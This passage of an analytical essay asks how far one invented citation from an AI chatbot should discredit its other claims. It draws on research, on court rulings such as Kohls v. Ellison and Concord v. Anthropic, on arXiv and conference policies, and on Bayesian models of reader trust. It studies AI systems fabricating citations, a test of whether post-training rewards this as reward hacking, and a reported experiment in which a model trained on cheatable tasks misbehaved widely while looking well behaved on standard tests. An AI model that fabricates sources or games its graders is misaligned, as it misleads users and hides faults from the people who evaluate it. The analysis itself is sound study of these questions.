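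A citation is especially likely to fail independently of the answer when the system produces it in a separate step. The earlier experiment by van Dort and Heuss suggested that answering and citing are partly separate processes even within one model. In Szeider's results, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web search changed the unfamiliar name "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" while writing out a reference. This was a copying error, so what the model had written about the paper's findings could still be right.

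Hirsch and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often this happens, because they counted made-up content separately from faulty citation. They called a sentence a hallucination if nothing in the material given to the component that wrote it supported the sentence. They called it a citation fault if the material did support the sentence, but the citations were missing or incomplete or the material itself had no source.

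| System | Sentences with adequate citations | Share of errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

In MS-Agent, a failed citation was usually a clerical error: reports sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of the web page the note was based on. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator often attached a precise, made-up statistic to a real page that did not contain it, so a failed citation almost always meant that the claim was also unfounded.

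TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model than the orchestrators of the other two systems, which may explain the difference. The study covers only 20 research tasks per system, and a sentence that matches a component's notes can still be false if the notes are wrong. Even so, the table shows that one value of ρ could not describe all AI systems, because the same failed citation is weak evidence against the claim in one system and strong evidence in another.

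### A lie or a slip

*Falsus in uno* requires a wilful falsehood, so a defender of the maxim would ask whether the model knew its citation was false. A model's stated confidence doesn't show this. Alrajeh had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 1, and the mean was 0.91 for wrong citations and 0.95 for correct answers. The models could have replied that no such article existed or that they were unsure.

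Most of these citations named real articles on a different subject rather than invented ones. A confidence rating of 0.91 fits both a lie and an honest mistake, because a liar would claim to be sure and a mistaken witness might really be sure. The model also writes this rating itself, and may write a high number out of habit.

Another possibility is that models learn to invent sources in training because the people or programs that grade their answers prefer answers with sources but never look the sources up. This would be a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to capture. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* and registered the predictions before collecting any data.

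Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 versions of the open models Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Some were base models, which have learned only to continue text. The others had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third about obscure ones, and a third about works that don't exist.

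When Naboulsi asked the post-trained models for at least two citations, the share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 34 to 74 percent. When Naboulsi asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations, the share was about 45 percent, so length explains only part of the rise. The scoring procedure in the original plan gave a smaller rise, from 32 to 57 percent, but Naboulsi corrected it after finding that it accepted too many references as real.

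The three base models invented fewer citations when asked for them, partly because they seldom cited anything. But a fourth base model, from the Qwen family and added to the study later, invented more. The safest conclusion is about the post-trained models, which were all open models with at most 72 billion parameters.

The prediction most specific to reward hacking failed. Naboulsi expected post-training to increase invention most for obscure works, where honesty would require admitting ignorance and bluffing would be easy. Invention rose steeply with post-training, but about as steeply for well-known works as for obscure ones. Most of the rise came in the first stage, in which a model imitates sample answers, before the stages that train it on preferences or rewards. Imitation explains that timing at least as well as reward hacking does.

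Naboulsi also built a simple grader that used only surface features of the citations. The post-trained models' answers scored higher 86 percent of the time, largely because they cited more. A careless grader could therefore encourage models to invent citations, but this result does not show that one did. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven".

The most direct evidence about knowledge comes from Naboulsi, who trained a simple classifier on the internal values of one of the models, Tülu 3 8B, to separate invented citations from real ones. Given one invented and one real citation from questions it had not seen, the classifier would pick out the invented one about 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Question difficulty explained almost none of this result. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than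 chance on citations.

So the internal values of at least this model differ between invented and real citations. Naboulsi explicitly declines to conclude from this that the model knows a citation is fake. The experiment does not show that the model uses the difference when it writes, and the failure of the second classifier suggests that the difference is not a general marker of falsehood.

On this evidence, an AI that invents a citation is like a student who bluffs in an exam because the question asks for a source. Story's phrase "gross insensibility" to the difference between truth and falsehood describes this behaviour rather well, although he used it of perjurers and inferred it from deliberate lies. An invented citation is neither an ordinary slip nor a proven lie, so the strict condition for *falsus in uno* is not met. The unreliable memory that Posner describes is a better ground for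 distrust.

A request for sources can lead a model to invent any of the references it writes from memory, so one invented reference is a good reason to suspect the others. It is a weaker reason to doubt a claim the model would have made without the request.

### A spreading habit

One reason to distrust a liar on every subject is that a lie may reveal a lasting trait. The counterpart in a model would be a bad habit that spread after being learned in one narrow area. Naboulsi describes a 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained an advanced model on 80 tasks that the researchers knew it could cheat on. The model then misbehaved far outside those tasks, although it looked as well behaved as before on many standard tests.

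Habits can therefore spread, and ordinary testing may miss them. But Qi and colleagues chose tasks that were easy to exploit and did not study citations, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model that learns to invent references also becomes less truthful about other things.

Even a habit that did spread would matter less to a reader than a witness's character matters to a juror. A juror doesn't know beforehand how honest a witness is, and a lie helps to settle that. A chatbot's users all get their answers from the same model, so testers can measure how often it is wrong. That error rate already includes the effect of any general habit, so one more bad citation adds little for a reader who knows the rate. The citation can still be a sign of a problem with this particular answer, such as a topic on which the model is unreliable, a false page among its sources, or a reply produced without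 the search the reader thought had been run.

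## Disbelief as a penalty: courts and arXiv on invented citations

Lawyers, expert witnesses and scientists have copied invented citations from chatbots into documents that other people had to judge. Some judges and editors who caught them threw out the whole document, partly because they thought the rest was less likely to be right and partly as a penalty to make authors more careful.

A judge who disbelieves a whole document because of one error may be drawing an inference or imposing a penalty, and it can be hard to tell which because the outcome is the same. If someone proved the rest of the document true, only the penalty would still make sense. An inference also depends on how the error came about, since that affects what else is likely to be wrong, while a penalty depends more on who was at fault and who will hear about it.

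### An expert on misinformation

Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of a candidate shortly before an election in order to hurt the candidate or influence the result. A deepfake is a realistic but fabricated video, image or recording. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged the law in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. In that case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, they asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law during the case. The state's attorney general responded with sworn declarations from two experts, Jevin West of the University of Washington and Jeff Hancock of Stanford.

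Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft his declaration, which cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He explained how the errors had happened and stood by everything he had said, and the attorney general asked to file a corrected version.

In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to consider any of Hancock's testimony, although she did not dispute his expertise, found his explanation plausible, and did not believe he had cited fake sources on purpose. *Falsus in uno* requires a wilful falsehood, so it would not have justified rejecting the rest of his declaration. Her ruling still had the same effect as the maxim's mandatory form, which requires disregarding all the testimony of a witness who lied.

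Some of the judge's reasons are inferences. She wrote that Hancock's use of fake citations "shatters his credibility with this Court," and that expert testimony has to be reliable. She was also troubled that he normally runs the citations in his academic articles through reference software but had not done so here. That omission is the best evidence in the order against the rest of the declaration, because a safeguard he usually relied on was missing throughout. But it is a better reason to doubt his other citations than his knowledge of his own field.

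Other reasons Provinzino gave are about penalty and have no bearing on whether Hancock was right about deepfakes. She wrote that fake sources waste the other side's money and the court's time and damage the legal system's reputation. Lawyers who cite them face steep consequences, and she thought an expert should too.

Provinzino's argument about the oath mixes the two. People who sign under penalty of perjury tend to take more care, which gives a court some reason to trust them, and Hancock's errors showed that the oath had not made him more careful. This is an inference, close to the old argument that a broken oath removes the reason for belief. But she added that she could not accept false statements in a sworn declaration, "innocent or not," and that objection would apply even if every other sentence in the declaration were true.

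On balance, the order is more a penalty than an inference. Provinzino allowed that Hancock's propositions might all be accurate, but this did not change her decision. A corrected declaration would have given her real sources to check, but she dismissed the request to file one as moot because she had already decided to ignore his testimony. The best reply comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers, who argued, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), that if Hancock had reviewed his draft too loosely to notice fictitious articles, the whole report was in doubt. That is a fair reason to give the report less weight, but it doesn't explain why real sources could not restore some of that weight.

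The exclusion did little harm to the state's case. Provinzino admitted West's declaration, which covered much of the same ground, and denied the injunction on the same day. The plaintiffs appealed, and in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld the denial. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), the court held that Kohls had no standing to sue, because the law does not cover videos labelled as parody, and that Franson had waited sixteen months without a good explanation. The appeal was not about Hancock, so the ruling did not affirm his exclusion.

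### A real article under the wrong name

Four months after Provinzino's order, a federal magistrate judge in California dealt with a milder case. Music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics, and the two sides disagreed about how many records of conversations with Claude the company should hand over as a sample. The number depended on the margin of error, and the standard formula is:

sample size = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × m²)

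Here 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, p is the expected share of relevant records, and m is the margin of error as a fraction of that share. The parties agreed on everything except m. With p at 0.00006, the publishers' 5 percent margin requires about 25.6 million records, and Anthropic's 25 percent margin requires about one million.

Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, defended the wider margin in a declaration. One of her footnotes cited an article with a nonexistent title and listed authors who had never worked together. In Dukanovic (2025), *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, one of Anthropic's lawyers explained that a colleague had found a real article through Google, and that she herself had then asked Claude to format the citation. Claude kept the right journal, year and link but changed the title and authors. The article recommends a margin between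 10 and 50 percent for rare events, which supports what Chen said.

In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the publishers asked Judge Susan van Keulen to strike the whole declaration. She struck only paragraph 9, which relied on the article, but noted that the error undermined the declaration's overall credibility. She distinguished *Kohls* because the article in *Concord* existed and a person had found it. The distinction concerns inference, since a formatting mistake is weaker evidence against an expert's opinion than a nonexistent source.

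The narrow remedy, striking paragraph 9, looks more like a penalty than an inference, and the broad remark looks more like an inference. Van Keulen gave no reason to think the paragraph was false, and the article behind it was the only source whose contents the lawyers had just sworn to in detail. She did point out that nobody had given the certification required by the trial judge's standing order, under which lead counsel must personally verify a filing's accuracy.

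She based her remark about credibility on a failed check. Anthropic's lawyers said they had checked the citations by hand, and van Keulen could not see how a completely different title had got past them. If they had missed that, they might have missed other things. Dukanovic did admit two more errors from the same round of formatting, a wrong title in another footnote and a stray word in the name of a consulting firm. This fits the earlier evidence that errors cluster when they share a cause. But all three errors were in the wording of the citations, and nobody showed that Chen's statistics were wrong.

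Judge van Keulen still used Chen's evidence. At the hearing, Chen had accepted any margin from 10 to 50 percent, and the publishers' expert any margin from 5 to 25 percent. Van Keulen took the overlap, 10 to 25 percent, and chose 11.3 percent, which gives a sample of five million. If she had ignored Chen, the other expert's range would have allowed a sample of up to 25.6 million. Chen's lower limit reduced that maximum to about 6.4 million. The margin van Keulen chose was near the publishers' end of the overlap, and the damage to the declaration may have been part of the reason. She called that damage a factor in her conclusion but did not say how large a factor it was.

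### When exclusion decides the case

Provinzino's words about Hancock have since helped end a lawsuit, *LeDoux v. Outliers*. The plaintiff was a nurse who said the Army had court-martialed her after she took tainted supplements, according to Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026). NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports that her lawyer had filed dozens of inaccurate citations. In July 2026, the federal court in Tacoma, Washington, fined the lawyer $3,000.

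In August the same court excluded one of the nurse's experts. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* reports that the judge found the expert's multiple fake citations "shatter" his credibility and held his opinions inherently unreliable under the federal rule on expert testimony. Without him the nurse lacked enough evidence to reach a trial, and she lost the case permanently.

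The inference was stronger here than in *Kohls*. The lawyer conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that two AI tools, which she said she did not understand, had produced the false citations. The experts apparently checked nothing. A judge could reasonably doubt whether the reports contained the experts' own opinions, whereas nobody doubted that Hancock held the views he signed.

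Whether a court excludes an expert for unreliability or as a penalty matters more when the exclusion decides the case. If the expert's opinion was unreliable, it could not prove the nurse's claim, regardless of who was at fault, but if the exclusion was a penalty, it fell mostly on a client who had not written the citations. A judge who uses the language of *Kohls* adopts both reasons, but the penalty did little harm in that case because the state had a second expert and won anyway.

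### Fining the lawyer, deciding the case

When the invented citations are in a legal brief, a judge can more easily punish the lawyer and still decide the case correctly. A brief argues from statutes and earlier decisions, which the judge can read without trusting the lawyer.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, did this in a dispute over a lawyer's conduct. A trial judge had ordered the lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, and his firm to pay about $33,000 towards their opponents' legal fees. On appeal, his colleague Heather Hersh filed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, most of them attached to real cases. She wrote that one decision had reversed a sanctions award that it had in fact upheld.

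The appeal judges demanded an explanation from Hersh in December 2025. In January, they ruled for her side and threw out the $33,000 order, although they already knew how bad the brief was. In February, Elrod (2026) fined Hersh $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Hersh had first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases," but the judges had searched the legal databases she named and had not found the false quotations. Elrod wrote that Hersh would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

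The Ninth Circuit followed the same order in an asylum case. Mike Sethi's opening brief cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder," and attributed quotations to two real cases that do not contain them. Sethi called the fake cases typographical errors and offered substitutes that did not support his points. At the hearing, his colleague William Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The court granted their clients' petition in November 2025, and in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) it fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months.

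The judges in *Lnu* reasoned almost entirely in terms of penalty. They held that a lawyer who signs and files a false citation breaks the rules, whether a machine or a person made it up, and whether or not another case supports the same point. They wrote that they were explaining themselves at length to warn the lawyers who practise before them. One of the three, Judge Bea, had written in *Li v. Holder* that a liar's oath is worth nothing. But in *Lnu* the false statements came from the lawyers, and the clients did not lose their appeal because of them.

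The judges in *Lnu* still treated the first fake cases as a reason to examine the two lawyers' other work, though not as proof that it contained errors. They found a false quotation and two misdescribed cases in the reply brief, and five citations to nonexistent cases in briefs Sethi had filed for other clients. "Eduardo v. Garland" appeared again in one of those briefs.

Other courts have acted against the document itself, with varying severity:

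- The Ninth Circuit struck a whole brief in 2024, in *Grant v. City of Long Beach*, because almost all of its citations were fabricated or inaccurate. Little was left to weigh, so inference and penalty pointed the same way.
- A Missouri appeals court dismissed an appeal in *Kruse v. Karlan*, one of the cases Provinzino cited, over a brief with multiple fake citations. Dismissal goes further than ignoring the brief, because the litigant loses any chance that the court will find an error without its help.
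- In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *An v. Archblock, Inc*, a judge denied a motion for documents in April 2025 because it rested on false citations. The letter opinion in *An v. Archblock* warned that another lapse could bring fines, stricken filings or the end of the lawsuit.
- In a patent case, a judge named Robinson let the lawyers for a company called Lexos delete the false citations from their brief but add nothing new, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief*. The rest of the brief stood. The lawyers bore a cost, since they could not look for real cases to fill the gaps, but the judge did not have to pretend that the sound parts were unsound.

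The Delaware Court of Chancery faced the problem again in 2026, in *Leiske v. Kidd*. Five days after the plaintiffs filed a brief, the defendants found fictitious citations and fabricated quotations in it. The plaintiffs' corrected version removed quotation marks but kept some of the false descriptions of cases. In July the judge ordered the lawyer and the firm to explain under oath how they had used AI, and left the question of sanctions until afterwards. A judge needs to know how an error happened to decide what to infer from it, and here the judge needed the same information to set a penalty.

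Judges also disagree about whether any penalty is due. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a creditor's lawyer to take care, while Judge Hamilton dissented and wanted sanctions because the errors had made the court's work harder. Their disagreement did not concern how many of the lawyer's other statements were true.

### "We can't trust anything in the paper"

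Many scientists post papers on arXiv before peer review. On May 14, 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced on the social network X a penalty for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of this, Dietterich (2026) wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper." The authors face a one-year ban, and after that arXiv will accept their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them first.

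His examples of such evidence were invented references and remarks the model had left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note telling the authors to fill in the real numbers from their experiments. This high threshold should spare an author who gets a year or a page number wrong. But such evidence is incontrovertible proof only that nobody read that piece of text carefully. It doesn't show how much else in the paper is wrong.

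Dietterich argued for the wider conclusion in an interview with Nature by asking, if authors are not checking these simple things, "what else are they not checking for?" His argument has the structure of *falsus in uno*, with carelessness in place of dishonesty. It is a good argument about anything else the model wrote, such as a summary of earlier work or a table of results, but it is much weaker for a proof that the authors worked out by hand before asking a chatbot to tidy the bibliography. "Anything in the paper" is therefore too broad.

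The inference does not explain the ban either. ArXiv does not promise that its papers are correct, and it hosts many that later turn out to be wrong. The ban also covers an author's next paper, however good it is, and ends after a year whether or not the author has become more careful. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv was publicizing the sanctions to deter people. The condition that follows the ban, by contrast, requires confirmation by independent reviewers, which the third view recommends for a source that has lost its claim to trust. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the condition applies only in some cases and that arXiv typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers.

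Most of the objections were about fairness. Some academics thought a year was too harsh for a first offence. arXiv holds every author responsible for the whole paper, so the mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked what would happen if a stranger put his name on a bad paper without telling him. Sigurðsson answered that co-authors are responsible only if they agreed to be listed. If a member of a collaboration of thousands broke the rule, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find and discipline that person, though it might also suspend them. Another critic, Justin Angel, predicted that arXiv would go easier on well-known researchers at privileged institutions. Dietterich conceded that both the detection software and the moderators could be biased, and invited researchers to study the problem.

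Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, doubted that arXiv could enforce the rule. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March, and that a recent study found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. Richardson expected thousands of offending papers a year, each needing a decision and possibly an appeal. He argued that authors will have little reason to change if arXiv punishes only a few of them.

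These are all objections to a penalty. A reader who finds an invented reference has the same reason to doubt the paper whether or not arXiv punishes its authors.

The physics blog 4 gravitons (2026) asked why invented citations are possible when a system could automatically link each reference to a real paper and report an error if there was none. Such a system would spare readers a lot of trouble, but it would also weaken Dietterich's inference. Even careless authors' bibliographies would list only real papers, so moderators would lose one of the easiest signs that nobody had checked the rest of the paper.

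### Papers that reviewers had already accepted

The organisers of NeurIPS had responded much more mildly four months earlier, after GPTZero found invented citations in at least 53 of the more than 4,000 papers it searched from the 2025 conference. The conference's board said that even if 1.1 percent of papers had such errors, their content was "not necessarily invalidated" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted reference.

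The board considered only what could be inferred from the false citations, and its answer was correct but limited. *Concord* shows that a formatting request can produce a false title and false authors for a real article. But "not necessarily" is a weak claim. It would be more useful to know how much more often these 53 papers are wrong than the rest, and the board had no figures on that. GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that about half of them were probably written by AI or with heavy use of it. If so, formatting is an unlikely excuse for many of them, though AI-detection software is known for false alarms and GPTZero sells it.

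Jessica (2026), a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, thought the board had asked the wrong question. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, she argued that a paper with an invented reference is as bad as one with invented experimental results, and that how likely its main conclusions are to be correct "doesn't matter." She knew the cause could be innocent, because a friend had given a model a complete list of correct references to reformat and the model had added a nonexistent paper with the friend as an author.

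This is almost purely an argument for a penalty. Jessica did not much mind whether the 2025 authors corrected their papers or withdrew them, as long as NeurIPS made clear that it would not tolerate invented references in future. She also inferred that authors who skip the check usually don't prioritize getting the facts right, but her conclusion doesn't need that inference, and her friend is a counterexample to it.

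NeurIPS could have been stricter, because it already counted invented citations as grounds for rejecting or retracting a paper, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. At another AI conference, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the programme chairs rejected more than 100 papers that they had already accepted, after human experts confirmed that the references did not exist (ACL, 2026). They did so whether a person or a model had invented the references.

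The chairs had no new evidence against the findings, and they acknowledged that reviewers had judged the papers worthy. They still wrote that a fabricated citation compromises "the integrity of the entire document," which sounds like an inference about the findings. A later update referred the authors to the normal resubmission process, so the same results could still appear with corrected references. The authors lost time, and the chairs recognized that some might already have made travel plans.

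### A reader with one AI answer

A penalty works only if someone learns from it. Hersh can check her next brief, and other lawyers can read what happened to her. But when a person finds an invented citation in a chatbot's answer and decides to disbelieve the other nine claims, nobody learns anything, because that decision doesn't change the model or reach the company that trained it. Reporting the error or switching to another product might have some effect if enough people did it, but neither requires disbelieving a claim that may be true.

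Disbelief also penalizes the wrong party when a reader ignores a correct statement about a medicine, because only the reader is worse off. In court, the penalty fell on the side that had relied on Hancock, which lost the benefit of his testimony when Provinzino ignored it.

This changes if the reader puts the answer into a court filing, an article or a report for an employer. The reader is then its author, owes other people the check that Hancock skipped, and can fairly expect a penalty for skipping it. Someone who only wants to know what to believe can ignore the wasted court time, the broken oath and the need to set an example, and consider only what the bad citation implies about the rest of the answer.

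## What to keep of an AI answer after one bad citation

The reader who asked a chatbot whether weight-loss medicines help people with high blood pressure has ten claims, each with its own citation. One citation is bad, and nobody has opened the other nine. Suppose the answer's main conclusion is that the medicines prevent strokes. Its other claims include that patients lost weight, that their blood pressure fell, and that many felt sick. Several of the citations may lead to the same trial.

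### The ten claims under each view

A reader who disbelieves the whole answer discards all ten claims and starts again with another source, such as a doctor or a published review. This avoids every error in the answer but loses every true claim. It is also stricter than *Siewe*, under which a liar's corroborated evidence can still count. A reader who followed *Siewe* would keep the blood pressure claim after finding it in a medical textbook.

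A reader who weighs each claim separately removes the bad citation and treats its claim as unsourced. For each of the other nine claims, the reader asks how plausible it is and whether whatever caused the bad citation is likely to have affected it too. This works best for people who already know something about the subject. A nurse might notice an implausible dose, but most people ask a chatbot about medicines because they don't know the answer.

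A reader who relies only on independently confirmed claims does not yet rely on any of the ten. They open the sources for the claims that matter, believe the claims those sources support, and suspend judgment on the rest. Someone who only wants to know whether to ask a doctor about the medicines may need to confirm just two or three. A reader who follows this approach would check sources even if the first citation had been good, so the bad citation mainly affects how many checks seem worth making.

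The disagreement is therefore about the claims that nobody has checked. Disbelieving them and suspending judgment have the same practical result if the reader has to act at once, since neither would justify taking a medicine. The two differ if the reader has more time, because a reader who suspends judgment still has nine references to follow up.

### What the kind of error changes

If the cited article does not exist, the claim has no source but may still be true. One invented reference is a reason to suspect the others, so the reader should look up the other nine titles, which takes a few minutes, before checking any one of them in depth. Asking the chatbot again with web search on may turn up real sources, though the second answer does not itself confirm the first.

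A garbled citation is less serious if the reader can find the real work. In *Concord*, the citation gave a false title, but the actual article supported what the data scientist had said. If the real work also supports the AI's claim, the reader can correct the reference and keep the claim. One wrong year is a reason to expect others, but it casts little doubt on the claim that the patients' blood pressure fell.

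A citation that doesn't support its claim gives the reader more reason to doubt that claim, because the reader has looked where the evidence was supposed to be and found none. If the trial measured only weight and blood pressure, the claim about strokes may be the chatbot's extrapolation. If the trial counted strokes and found no reduction, it contradicts the claim and gives the reader a reason to disbelieve it. To find more errors of this kind, the reader has to open the other nine works.

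A claim can be roughly right even when the quotation supporting it is not in the cited source. Verma reproduces a citation from a real court filing that correctly identifies the case *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* and quotes a sentence calling a lawyer's duty to supervise "nondelegable". The sentence does not appear in the opinion, but it resembles principles that the *Zubulake* decisions discuss. A lawyer who found the error would have to delete the quotation, but could then look for a passage that makes the point.

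### The main conclusion and shared sources

A bad citation for the main conclusion leaves the reader's question unanswered, however good the other nine citations are. Sound evidence that the medicines cause nausea doesn't answer a question about strokes. If the bad citation is for a side claim, such as the year a medicine went on sale, the reader can drop that claim.

An error in a more important claim does the reader more harm, but it isn't necessarily better evidence about the other claims. Jurors can learn something about a witness who lies on a material point. But a chatbot's wrong citation for the stroke claim may have the same cause as a wrong citation for the sale date, and if so, either error is equally good evidence about the rest of the answer.

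A bad citation matters more for other claims that rely on the same source. Suppose the claims about weight, blood pressure and nausea all cite one trial. If the trial does not exist, all three lose their support, but the reader should count this as one error. If the trial exists, the reader can check all three claims by opening it. It may support the figures for weight and blood pressure but contain nothing about nausea, in which case the reader should keep the first two claims.

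Claims in an answer can also depend on each other as steps in an argument. For example, the argument may be that the medicines reduce weight, that weight loss lowers blood pressure, and that lower blood pressure prevents strokes. An error in any of these steps makes the argument unsound, even if the conclusion has a good citation to a study of something else. A reader with time for only a few checks should start with the steps the conclusion depends on.

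### How many clean checks offset one failure

A reader who keeps checking may find that the next few citations are good. How quickly confidence in the remaining claims should then recover depends on how reliability varies from one answer to another. Two simple mathematical models give very different results. In both, a claim passes a check if its source exists and supports it. The numbers in the models are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for current chatbots.

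In the first model, reliability varies by degree. Each answer has some share of claims that would pass, and the share can be anything from 0 to 1. A beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a share, represents the reader's opinion with two numbers, a and b. They act like a record of earlier passes and failures, so the chance that the next claim passes is:

μ = a ÷ (a + b)

A pass adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 1 to b. After one failure and k clean checks, the chance that the next claim passes is:

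(a + k) ÷ (a + b + 1 + k)

Setting this equal to the original μ and solving for k gives the number of clean checks that offset one failure:

k = a ÷ b = μ ÷ (1 − μ)

If μ is 0.9, the reader needs nine clean checks to offset the failed one. An answer that is 90 percent reliable should average nine passes and one failure in ten checks, so that record leaves the reader's opinion where it started. If μ is 0.5, the reader needs one clean check, and if μ is 0.99, the reader needs 99.

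After one failure, nine clean checks restore the chance to 90 percent, however firmly the reader held the original opinion. With a = 9 and b = 1, the failure lowers the chance from 90 to 82 percent. With a = 90 and b = 10, it lowers the chance only to 89 percent, but each clean check also raises it by less.

For the ten-claim answer, the reader regains the original confidence only after checking all nine remaining claims, and by then no unchecked claim is left. The checks are still worth making, because each one settles the claim it tests.

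### When an answer is either sound or broken

The second model has two types of answer, sound and broken. Suppose 95 percent of answers are sound, and each of their claims passes a check with probability 0.95. The other 5 percent are broken, perhaps because the chatbot misread the question, and each of their claims passes with probability 0.30. Before any check, the chance that a claim passes is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 92 percent.

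Now imagine 10,000 answers, with one claim checked in each. The 9,500 sound answers produce 475 failures and the 500 broken ones produce 350. A reader who finds a failure therefore has a 58 percent chance of holding a sound answer, although broken answers are rare. The chance that the next claim passes is:

0.58 × 0.95 + 0.42 × 0.30 ≈ 0.67

About 407 of the 475 sound answers would pass three further checks, but only about 9 of the 350 broken ones would. If the reader's answer passes all three, it is almost certainly sound, and the chance that the next claim passes rises to about 94 percent, slightly higher than before the reader found the error.

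For a fair comparison, the beta model in this table starts from the same 92 percent and falls to the same 67 percent after the failure.

| Clean checks after the failure | Next claim passes, if reliability varies by degree | Next claim passes, if answers are sound or broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 74% | 83% |
| 2 | 79% | 91% |
| 3 | 82% | 94% |
| 5 | 86% | 95% |
| 8 | 90% | 95% |

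The models differ because only one allows for answers between sound and broken. When reliability varies by degree, an answer might have 70 percent of its claims pass. Such an answer passes three checks about a third of the time, so three clean checks do not rule it out. In the two-type model, the only alternative to a sound answer is a broken one, which passes three checks less than 3 percent of the time. After three clean checks, the reader can therefore conclude that the bad citation was an occasional slip in a sound answer.

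Real chatbots show both patterns. The engineering answer that misread "BVI noise" was broken in this sense, since everything after the misreading concerned the wrong subject. The support rates that Onweller and colleagues measured varied widely from model to model, which looks more like a matter of degree. A reader who can't tell which pattern applies can treat the two columns as a rough range. After three clean checks, that range is 82 to 94 percent, which may be enough to decide what to read next but isn't enough to choose a dose.

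If the next check after the bad citation also fails, the chance that another claim passes drops to 53 percent in the beta model and 36 percent in the two-type model. The reader would then usually do better to start again with another source than to keep checking this answer.

The models can also be used to estimate what a reader loses by discarding everything after the first failure. At 67 percent, about six of the nine unchecked claims are sound and three are not, so a reader who discards them all loses two sound claims for every bad one avoided. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It probably is for a claim that two medicines are safe together, but probably not for a claim about the price of a medicine.

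One bad citation reduces confidence in a conclusion that depends on several claims more than in any one of those claims. In the two-type model, the chance that three claims would all pass is 82 percent before the failure and 51 percent after it. Cubing 0.67 gives only 30 percent, which is too low because claims in the same answer tend to pass or fail together. The reader whose conclusion about strokes needs three steps should give it no better than even odds until they have checked those steps.

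### What counts as a clean check

These recoveries assume that a broken answer would often fail the check. A check that sound and broken answers pass equally often gives no reason to change the estimate, as with the informant's plaid shirt. Checking only whether a source exists is nearly as uninformative. Suppose the cited works exist 99 percent of the time in sound answers and 95 percent of the time in broken ones. After the first failure, three successful catalogue searches would raise the chance that the next claim holds up from 67 to only 69 percent, while three successful checks that the source supports the claim would raise it to 94 percent.

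It also matters which claims the reader checks. Even an unreliable answer may pass if the reader checks only familiar claims, such as the link between obesity and high blood pressure. The checks are more informative when they cover claims as specific and obscure as the ones left unchecked, and when they use different sources.

Asking a second chatbot to check the citations saves time, but its acceptances and rejections are not equally informative. In Verma's tests on court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about 96 percent of the good citations and 64 percent of those with a wrong page, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that a citation is good by only about 1.5. A rejection is much more informative, because the model rejected wrong pages about nine times as often as good citations. If a reader was initially 67 percent confident that a citation was good, and wrong pages were the only possible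 error, an acceptance would raise that confidence to about 75 percent and a rejection would lower it to about 19 percent.

A model's acceptance of a citation is stronger evidence against cruder errors, such as a case from an unrelated document, because the models caught nearly all of those. Verma also explicitly told the models to check that the cited page supported the claim. They then caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions and 7 to 36 points more in briefs, but they also rejected more good citations. A reader can use such a tool to decide which sources to open first, then read the cited passage for any claim that matters.

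### Trust before anyone finds an error

Most people never make these checks. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either search results for the answer or web addresses taken at random from other participants' questions. People could see an address by hovering over its number.

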